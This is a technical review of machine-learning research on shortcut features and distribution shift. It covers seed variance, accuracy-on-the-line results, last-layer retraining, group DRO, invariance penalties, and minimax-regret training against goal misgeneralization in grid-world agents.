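The random seed affected how much a language model relied on gender. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. They then used sentences about people in different professions, where the grammar was enough to determine the answer, and measured how much each model's choice changed with the pronoun's gender. The correlation between these changes and the real share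 of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report the largest differences in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

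Chance in the choice of test examples can't explain such a wide range, because each subcategory has about 1,000 pairs and the standard error is at most 1.6 points. But the pairs within a subcategory are built alike, so a small change in how a model weighs word overlap against word order could reverse its answer on hundreds of them. The models also behaved consistently on five of the six main categories. Even the best score on swapped pairs was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, so the seed probably affected how models weighed the two cues more than whether they learned to use grammar reliably.

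Later work suggests that this balance was a lasting property of each network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that models using sentence structure and models using word overlap lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

Smaller differences between seeds are more suspect because they may come mostly from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT, tested on data like the training data. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that it would have been 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation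 reflected real differences between the trained models.

### When accuracy before and after a shift rises together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that choosing the model with the best score on familiar test data usually helps accuracy after a shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. For many shifts, the points lay close to a line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of its test set, and 98.4% for models trained on older satellite images and tested on newer ones. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

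The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into the matching point on a bell curve. Miller and colleagues prove that a simple shift produces it. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

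Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift has about 82% after it, and one with 98% has about 92%.

This shift weakens all the useful features in the same proportion, so it doesn't matter which of them a model prefers. The random movement also has little effect, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights. Reversing a shortcut, by contrast, moves the data along a direction that many models have learned to use.

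The bird example can produce a rising line, a falling line or no relation, depending on how the models differ. The models in the table vary in the average evidence they get from the bird and the weight they give the background.

| Evidence from bird | Weight of background | Accuracy, 95% match | Accuracy, 5% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 95.3% | 52.4% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 97.9% | 70.7% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 99.1% | 84.9% |
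| 1.5 | 0.5 | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 98.0% | 93.6% |

The first three models differ only in how well they recognise birds, and those that recognise them better score higher on both tests. Among the models with bird evidence of 1.5, a larger weight on the background raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it when the match between bird and background is reversed. The last model nearly ties the second on familiar data but beats it by 23 points after the reversal. Differences between random seeds could arise in this way.

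This also helps reconcile Miller and colleagues' results with those of D'Amour and colleagues. A collection that runs from simple classifiers to modern networks varies widely in its ability to recognise objects, so that ability accounts for most of the variation in the plot. Fifty copies of one network have almost the same ability, so they differ mainly in which features they use.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and training on strongly altered images reduced the variation but didn't remove it. When the researchers added random noise to small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs.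 This agrees with their theory that the line can fit poorly if a shift changes some directions in the data more than others.

### When the relation weakens or reverses

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several cases where models with higher accuracy before a shift had lower accuracy after it. They warn that researchers who keep only the models that score best before the shift will never see this, because they discard the models that would have done best after it.

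When training labels are wrong, networks that are more accurate before a shift can be less accurate after it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to identify buildings and other sites in satellite images, where the region of the world served as a shortcut. With clean labels, accuracy before and after the shift rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, accuracy after the shift fell as accuracy before it rose. The relation stayed positive, though weaker, if they stopped training earlier or used smaller networks that couldn't fit all the wrong labels. Experiments with coloured digits gave similar results.

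The researchers' explanation is that a network has to use irrelevant details of an image to memorise a wrong label, and each one gives a shift another way to affect the output. Suppose that a linear classifier gives n such details a weight of 0.1 each, that the shift moves each one by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, and that the largest margin is 2. The shift then moves the output by an average of 0.05n, which equals the largest margin when n is 40. If each detail's shift also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the researchers' theorem implies that at least 56% of shifts will reverse a correct answer when n is 60, and at least 98% when n is 100. A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise, so in the researchers' simulations, more data lowered accuracy after the shift even though it raised accuracy before it.

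The rising line may also partly reflect the choice of tests. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so relying on one need not lower a model's accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of images where the trend did not hold, although it held for the benchmark as a whole. Their method looks for such groups, so finding some is less surprising than it would be in a random sample. Still, a strong overall correlation doesn't rule out failures on a recognisable kind of image.

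*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy after a shift and finds that they fail where the test groups combine categories with strongly correlated attributes. Within single categories of another dataset, where that correlation was absent, five of the methods had average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

A measure of which features a model uses might improve such forecasts. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores how closely a model's intermediate steps follow what the images show. Among models within one point of each other in accuracy, those with better scores lost 4% to 7% less accuracy after a shift. The paper's overall correlation of 0.83 is based on 24 data points from only eight models on three benchmarks, so it is much weaker evidence than 24 separate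 models would provide.

### Outputs on very unfamiliar inputs

When an input is unlike anything in the training data, a network may make little use of any feature. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards one constant, which is close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

f* = the constant f that minimises the average of L(f, yᵢ) over the training labels yᵢ,

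where L is the loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, f* is the share of each label in the training data. The researchers saw the drift on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers.

The researchers trace it to the size of the network's internal numbers. Training tunes each layer to respond to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced almost exactly f*.

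Suppose that 70% of the training images show landbirds. A constant prediction that ignores the image would then give "landbird" a probability of 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. If a clear photograph of a waterbird changes the log-odds by −5, the network predicts "waterbird" with 98% probability. If heavy noise shrinks that change to −0.5, the log-odds are 0.35, and the network predicts "landbird" with 59% probability.

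The loss determines whether the drift is useful. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward for each possible answer. Naming the correct class earned 1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As the images became noisier, this network declined more often. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the best action for each image, almost never declined, because the best action in training was always to name the correct class.

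One weakness in the evidence is that, for the product review dataset, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice could produce outputs near the constant even without drift.

Some shifted inputs don't produce this drift. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced a stronger internal signal than normal images, and outputs further from the constant. In a network that predicts age from photographs of faces, blurring produced the usual drift, but speckled noise led to higher predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise was an extreme value of a feature the network relied on, much like snow that registers as a very high value of a water feature. The drift also does little to prevent errors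 on an image of a waterbird in a forest, since the bird and the forest are both familiar and should each produce a strong signal.

### Feature contamination

A shift can lower accuracy even when the feature that changes never predicted the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their data, core features determine the label perfectly, while background features are independent of the label and change from positive in training to negative in testing. The network learns to classify new examples from the training distribution, but it also learns the background features and fails after the shift.

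The cause is that a ReLU unit learns only from examples that activate it. Take a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and a background feature that averages 0.5 in both classes. These are the average directions in which examples push the weights of a unit that favours the positive class:

| Type of unit | Push from positive examples (core, background) | Push from negative examples | Total |
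|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (2, 0) |
| ReLU, active only on positive examples | (1, 0.5) | none | (1, 0.5) |

The two classes' effects on the background weight cancel in the linear unit but not in the ReLU unit. With three such background features, the ReLU unit's average input on a positive example is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. If the background features change from 0.5 to −0.5, the average input falls to 0.25, and an example whose core feature is a little weak no longer activates the unit.

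Searching for features that correlate with the label would miss this problem. If half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds appeared in sunshine, sunshine would not correlate with the label, but a network could still be less accurate on cloudy days.

The importance of contamination is less clear in large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of pretrained ones such as CLIP, using only images from the training distribution. The copies were nearly as accurate as the originals on images from that distribution. On images shifted away from ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The researchers argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, because any shortcut in the original's representation should affect the original and its copy similarly.

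That argument seems incomplete. A copy has to match the original only on the training images, and there it could reproduce the original's response to a bird partly by using the water behind the bird. The copy would then have a shortcut that the original lacks. The theorem is good evidence that contamination can happen, but this experiment doesn't distinguish contamination from ordinary shortcut learning.

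### When a shortcut is worth keeping

If a correlation still holds when a model is used, a model that ignores it loses useful information. In the first table, when 95% of backgrounds match, the mixture is almost five points more accurate than the model that uses only the bird. It stays ahead on average as long as at least about 80% match. The background helps most when the bird is blurred or half hidden, when a person might also look at the surroundings.

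Specialised training methods have often disappointed. In their paper on benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues note that ordinary training often has the highest accuracy on popular tests of distribution shift. This could be because the shortcuts in those tests still predict the right answer, so a method that removes them looks worse than it would on tests where they mislead.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports how fine-tuning on examples designed to expose shortcuts affected two vision-language models, from the Llama and Qwen families. As the share of these examples in the fine-tuning data grew, both models became more accurate on unseen shortcuts of the same general kind and less accurate on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that the models had used shortcuts to do well on ordinary examples. The drop in accuracy may also have come from the smaller share of ordinary examples in the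 fine-tuning data.

Average accuracy can hide large losses on images where the shortcut fails. If 90% of backgrounds match in use, the mixture is right 96.4% of the time overall, about three points more than the model that uses only the bird. But on the 10% that don't match, it is right 69.1% of the time, 24 points less than the bird-only model. That may be a reasonable trade for a bird guide, but a hospital whose unusual patients make up that 10% might prefer the model with the lower average.

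## Methods that change which features are used

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in forests may still be able to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the Waterbirds dataset. They then tested each network on birds against land, water and plain grey backgrounds.

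| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any mismatched birds and did very badly on them in testing. Without a misleading background, though, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. A network's score for an image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to have still recognised mismatched birds, but the background affected its score more than the bird did.

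These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, which makes the result less surprising. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and fitted only a new output layer, using balanced images. Its accuracy in the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also trained on Waterbirds and had the same kind of output layer. Most of the ability to recognise the birds therefore came from pretraining, and training on Waterbirds left it intact. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

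### Retraining the last layer

If a network already represents the core feature, replacing its output layer may be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze everything else.
3. Take held-out images with labels for both the bird and the background. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
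4. Train a new output layer on these images by minimising the average logistic loss plus λ Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the layer's weights. This penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the selection and training ten times, then average the weights.

The earlier example, in which a classifier adds evidence from the bird to evidence from the background, shows why balanced data matter. If the bird is as informative as before, the background counts as +1 or −1, and a share m of the backgrounds match, the best score is

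3 × (evidence from the bird) + ln(m/(1 − m)) ×.

The background's weight is 2.94 when m is 95% and zero when m is 50%. So retraining on balanced images removes the background from the decision, although the frozen network still represents it.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the method with several others. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. The balanced subset method discards training examples until all groups are the same size. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

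| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Held-out data, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Balanced subset | Training and held-out data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and held-out data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
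| New last layer | Held-out data, to choose settings and train | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The new layer made the networks less accurate on data resembling the training set. Average accuracy, weighted to match the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. This drop is expected because the networks now ignore a cue that usually gives the right answer.

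The comparison also slightly favours retraining, because most of the other methods use the held-out data only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such data should train on it. Retraining the layer on the original training images worked much less well than using held-out images. A likely reason is that the network had memorised its minority training images by their incidental details, in which case a new layer trained on those images can use the same details and will again fail on new birds.

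### Whether a simple feature blocks a complex one

Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on images of digits stacked above vehicles ignored the vehicles completely. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20 without pretraining. They kept the digit as the shortcut and put another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half of the image as the core feature.

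When the shortcut digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% whether the digit was paired with another digit, clothing or a vehicle. A new output layer could still recover the other digit or the clothing with high accuracy. The vehicle was hard to recover with a perfectly reliable shortcut, but when the shortcut had failed in 1% or 5% of the training images, a new output layer could recover it almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

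These findings don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who tested whether networks relied on the vehicle, not whether they represented it. But the findings narrow the claim that a simple feature prevents a network from learning a complex one. A few counterexamples may produce enough gradient for the network to learn the complex feature, even if they are too rare to change which feature decides the answer. Without counterexamples, gradient starvation is more severe.

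How well the network represents the vehicle also depends on the optimizer. In Vasudeva and colleagues' version, the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 71.0% for a network trained with SGD, and from 14.2% to 84.7% for one trained with Adam.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the hardest case, in which digit and vehicle always agree. The method trains a series of small, fully connected networks on the same images and stops each one from using the strongest patterns of its predecessors. After each round, Yunis splits every weight matrix W into separate directions, ordered by strength, and records the three strongest on the input side. The next network starts from fresh random weights, and its gradients lose any component along the recorded directions:

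∇W ← ∇W (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are all the directions recorded so far. The same operation removes these directions from the weights.

In the first network, the two strongest directions of the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. In early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 60%, so the networks now depended on the vehicles. These later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary held-out images, because the vehicle is harder to classify than the digit.

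Yunis then tested how much information about the vehicle the middle layers contained. A linear classifier given these layers from five networks at once was 65.1% accurate for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The late figure varied by about 4 points, as much as the difference between the two figures, and Yunis warns that the classifier was large enough to have learned some of this itself. Some information about the vehicle probably survives in the early networks, but much less than the other experiments recovered when the digit occasionally failed.

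Blocking the strongest directions needs no group labels, but it assumes that the shortcut occupies those directions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives some support for this assumption. The patterns that its networks learned fastest focused on a patch added to images of digits and, in CelebA, on the background or the edges of the face more than on the hair. If the core feature were stronger than the shortcut, the method would block the core feature instead. The method also failed on larger image networks, where combining networks trained this way was no better than combining ordinary networks with different random seeds.

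### When the representation mixes the two features

Retraining the last layer can only change how much weight each internal number gets, so it can't separate two features if the same number responds to both. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found numbers that respond to two features in a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancerous ones did.

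| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Cancerous, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose, and the new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the network's internal activations. But some of the activations it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The researchers identified these activations from heat maps of the network's activity, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

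The ordinary network missed cancers about equally often with and without a patch, so the patch can't have been the main cause of those errors. A more likely cause is that harmless lesions outnumbered cancerous ones by 7.5 to 1 in training. Balancing the classes shifts the log-odds towards cancer by ln 7.5, or about 2. That alone would make the network catch more cancers and raise more false alarms.

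After retraining, the network was also much more accurate on lesions with a patch, whether harmless or cancerous, which is odd for a classifier meant to ignore patches. The researchers had to paste patches onto cancerous lesions because no real examples existed, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Balancing a dataset removes only the correlations that someone has balanced for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear classifiers trained to detect a concept inside a network often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept. Similarly, a new output layer trained on equal numbers of birds on land and water could still rely on another correlated feature, such as the lighting.

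Some feature preferences also arise in earlier layers, so retraining the last layer changes them little. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures repainted to remove their original texture. On the standard test images in which shape and texture conflict, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on such repainted pictures.

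### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa and colleagues developed group DRO, which changes the training of the whole network. Instead of the average loss, it minimises

the largest of L₁, L₂, …, where L_g is the average loss in group g.

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and alternates between two updates:

q_g ← q_g e^(ηL_g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

network weights ← network weights − step size × Σ q_g ∇L_g

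If the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.0, one update with η = 1 raises the weight of the worst group from 25% to 43%. If the network improves on that group, the weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss.

Someone must identify the shortcut feature, choose the groups and label every training image with its background. The method also works less well with large networks, because once a network has memorised its training data, every group's loss is close to zero and the group weights have little effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that most runs ended with networks that did poorly in the worst group. Good results depended on stopping training early, when accuracy in the worst held-out group was highest.

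They then asked whether group DRO teaches a network better features or only a better way to combine them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they replaced both networks' last layers by the same procedure, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialised methods they tried had an advantage of more than one or two points once every network had a new last layer. Retraining the last layer also restored the performance of networks that had trained for too long. So a network may rely more on the shortcut late in training without losing its information about the core feature.

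Ordinary training settings seem to work similarly. On CelebA, removing weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy by about 5 points, yet the network trained without it performed best of all after retraining. Changing the images, by contrast, can damage the representation. Deleting a random block from each training image made the Waterbirds networks worse even after retraining. The researchers suspect that this encourages the network to use the background, because a block often covers the whole bird but rarely the whole background.

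### Methods without group labels

Labelling the background of every image is expensive, and people can't label a shortcut they haven't noticed. Just Train Twice avoids most of this work by treating the first network's mistakes as likely minority examples and giving them extra weight when it trains a second network. This works if the first network relies on the shortcut and hasn't yet memorised the exceptions. It can also give extra weight to mislabelled images, since even a good classifier's predictions won't match their labels. Yunis objects that such methods ignore what else the network could learn from the examples it already classifies correctly. Just Train Twice also still needs group labels on held-out data to choose its settings, as did nearly all the methods that Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed.

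A method can't identify the core features just by keeping those most strongly associated with the label. *FiLoRA* (2026) tested this idea on a dataset of films labeled by genre. Features of appearance and surroundings, which the paper counts as mainly shortcuts, carried more information about the genre than several of the core features did. In a dataset of emotional expressions, the two kinds of feature were about equally informative.

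Preferring simple functions doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) tested its complexity penalty on images of digits stacked on vehicles. With or without the penalty, accuracy was about 48% when the researchers randomised the digits and 99.9% when they randomised the vehicles. A designer who wants the network to use the vehicle has to specify that somehow, because everything in the data favours the digit.

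The margin-limiting losses discussed earlier can help without group labels, but they too depend on the training data containing counterexamples. With language models, a person can specify the intended feature more directly by naming it in the prompt.

### Penalties for differences between environments

If data come from several sources, differences between them may reveal a shortcut. Suppose one photographer's backgrounds match the bird 95% of the time and another's 80% of the time, while the bird is equally informative in both collections. A method can then look for a classifier that is right for both collections without adjustment.

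Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. Its practical version multiplies the classifier's score f by a number w, fixed at 1, and checks whether changing w would lower the loss in any environment. The objective is

Σ [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(wf)/dw at w = 1)²], summed over environments e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The penalty is zero only if 1 is already a stationary value of w in every environment.

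For a classifier that uses only the background and always gives log-odds of s to the label it suggests, the derivative is

s × (σ(s) − m),

where m is the share of backgrounds that match and σ(s) is the classifier's confidence. To avoid the penalty, its confidence would have to be 95% in one collection and 80% in the other, which a single value of s can't achieve. A classifier that uses only the bird, and is 93.3% accurate in both collections, can avoid it by being 93.3% confident.

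This method needs environments that differ in how well the background predicts the label but not in how well the bird does, though it doesn't need a label for each image's background. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time in both collections, the penalty treats bird and background alike. If one photographer has a worse camera, the bird may be less informative in that collection, and the penalty then discourages use of the core feature. Whoever chooses the environments therefore supplies much of the knowledge about which features the model should use.

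Memorisation also weakens the penalty. For an example with margin m, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to a scale factor on the output, taken at 1, is −m/(1 + e^m), which is about −0.0005 at a margin of 10. A large network that fits every training image confidently therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to train several classifiers that all fit the training data but use different features. Yunis cites methods by Lee and colleagues and by Pagliardini and colleagues, both from 2022, that encourage classifiers to disagree on data from the setting where they will be used. These data need no labels. In a simple version with two classifiers, the objective is

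loss of classifier 1 + loss of classifier 2 + λ × (average of −ln d on the unlabelled data),

where d is the probability that the two classifiers give different answers. If they give "waterbird" probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then d = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

For an unlabelled photograph of a duck in a forest, if both classifiers use the bird and are 95% confident in "waterbird", d is 0.095 and the last term is 2.35. If one of them uses the background instead and is 95% confident in "landbird", d is 0.905 and the term falls to 0.10. Disagreeing about a duck on a lake would also lower the term, but it would raise the loss on the many labelled training images that look similar. The pair can therefore lower the objective most by disagreeing on images where bird and background conflict.

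This produces two classifiers but doesn't show which is better, so a person has to choose, either by labelling a few of the images on which the classifiers disagree or by examining which features each one uses. This takes far fewer labels than group DRO, because in the ideal case one labelled duck in a forest would be enough to choose. But the unlabelled data must contain enough images in which the bird and background conflict. Yunis points out that all such methods are limited because the setting in which a model will be used may not be known in advance. The classifiers may also differ in some other way that has nothing to do with the bird.

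### Comparisons with ordinary training

A better starting network can improve results as much as a special training method. Izmailov and colleagues used standard training on Waterbirds for 78 networks with different architectures and pretraining, then trained a new last layer for each. The best, a large convolutional network called ConvNext, reached 97.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with about 91% for group DRO on the usual ResNet-50. ConvNext had been pretrained on a larger dataset that included many of the same kinds of bird, and it reached 94% even when only its last layer was trained on Waterbirds images.

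In general, the networks with the highest accuracy on familiar data also had the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. The exception was chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a drain used to treat a collapsed lung. The new layer seldom improved on the old one there. On satellite photographs, grouped by region of the world, the best worst-group accuracy was only 50.6%, though this beat the best published result at the time, 47.6%. Features from pretraining help less on this task than they do with birds because it involves 62 kinds of site and pictures taken in later years.

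Carefully tuned simple methods also do well. Discarding data until the groups are equal in size came within about 3 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, though almost 9 points behind on MultiNLI, perhaps because it discards too many examples. Specialised training doesn't seem to have outperformed simple methods since, judging by the popular tests Salaudeen and colleagues discussed in 2025.

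The 2026 benchmark *SpurAudio* examined where in a network reliance on background noise arises. Classifiers that used only the first layer's output already did worse when the noise no longer matched the class, and the gap grew to about 10 points at the last layer. The paper concludes that information about the shortcut is present throughout the network. This is compatible with the success of retraining on balanced data, because the *SpurAudio* classifiers learned from a few recordings in which the noise and the class went together. A new last layer trained on such recordings would likely use the noise.

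### Training agents on the levels they handle worst

For agents, the counterpart of a minority example is a level in which the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different places, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes finding these levels automatically and showing them to the agent more often. An agent's regret in a level is the highest reward any policy could earn there minus the reward the agent earns.

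Suppose that 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, and the maximum is 1. Training that gets within 0.01 of the maximum could therefore produce this agent. The researchers prove that the same holds whenever such mazes are rare enough.

Minimax-regret training has a different objective:

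choose the policy that minimises (the largest average regret over all possible mixtures of levels).

An adversary picks the levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible. If the agent always went to the corner, the adversary would show it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1. The agent can reduce its regret only by learning to find the cheese.

The guarantee follows from the theory's assumption that the agent can observe the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. An adversary that minimized reward wouldn't give the same protection, because it could concentrate on levels where no policy can earn much.

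The researchers tested two practical approximations. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains on a stored set of those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels. The agent's three tasks, all on small grids, were to find cheese that was usually in a corner, to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and to open chests with keys. The researchers set the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the shortcut at values from 0.001% to 10%.

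Ordinary training needed about 10% of such levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. When ACCEL used the exact best reward for each level, it was very robust in all three tasks, even with the smallest nonzero share of such levels.

Designers don't usually know the best possible reward, however, so the more realistic version instead uses the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but always opens just one because it wastes time collecting useless keys. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. In an easier level, where it once opened ten chests and now averages eight, the estimate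 is 10 − 8 = 2. The adversary therefore chooses the easier level, where the agent doesn't learn to correct its mistake.

The adversary also has to find the informative levels. The methods became less reliable as these levels became rarer, and prioritised replay can't replay a kind of level that the training distribution never produces. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only if its random changes could move the cheese away from the corner.

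Unlike the designer of a balanced bird dataset, the person who trains the agent doesn't need to know which shortcut it might learn, because the reward function still rewards the agent for reaching the cheese when the cheese is somewhere unusual. The researchers assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels and acknowledge that in practice it may not be. If the reward were for reaching the corner instead, the adversary would find no regret in an agent that ignored the cheese.
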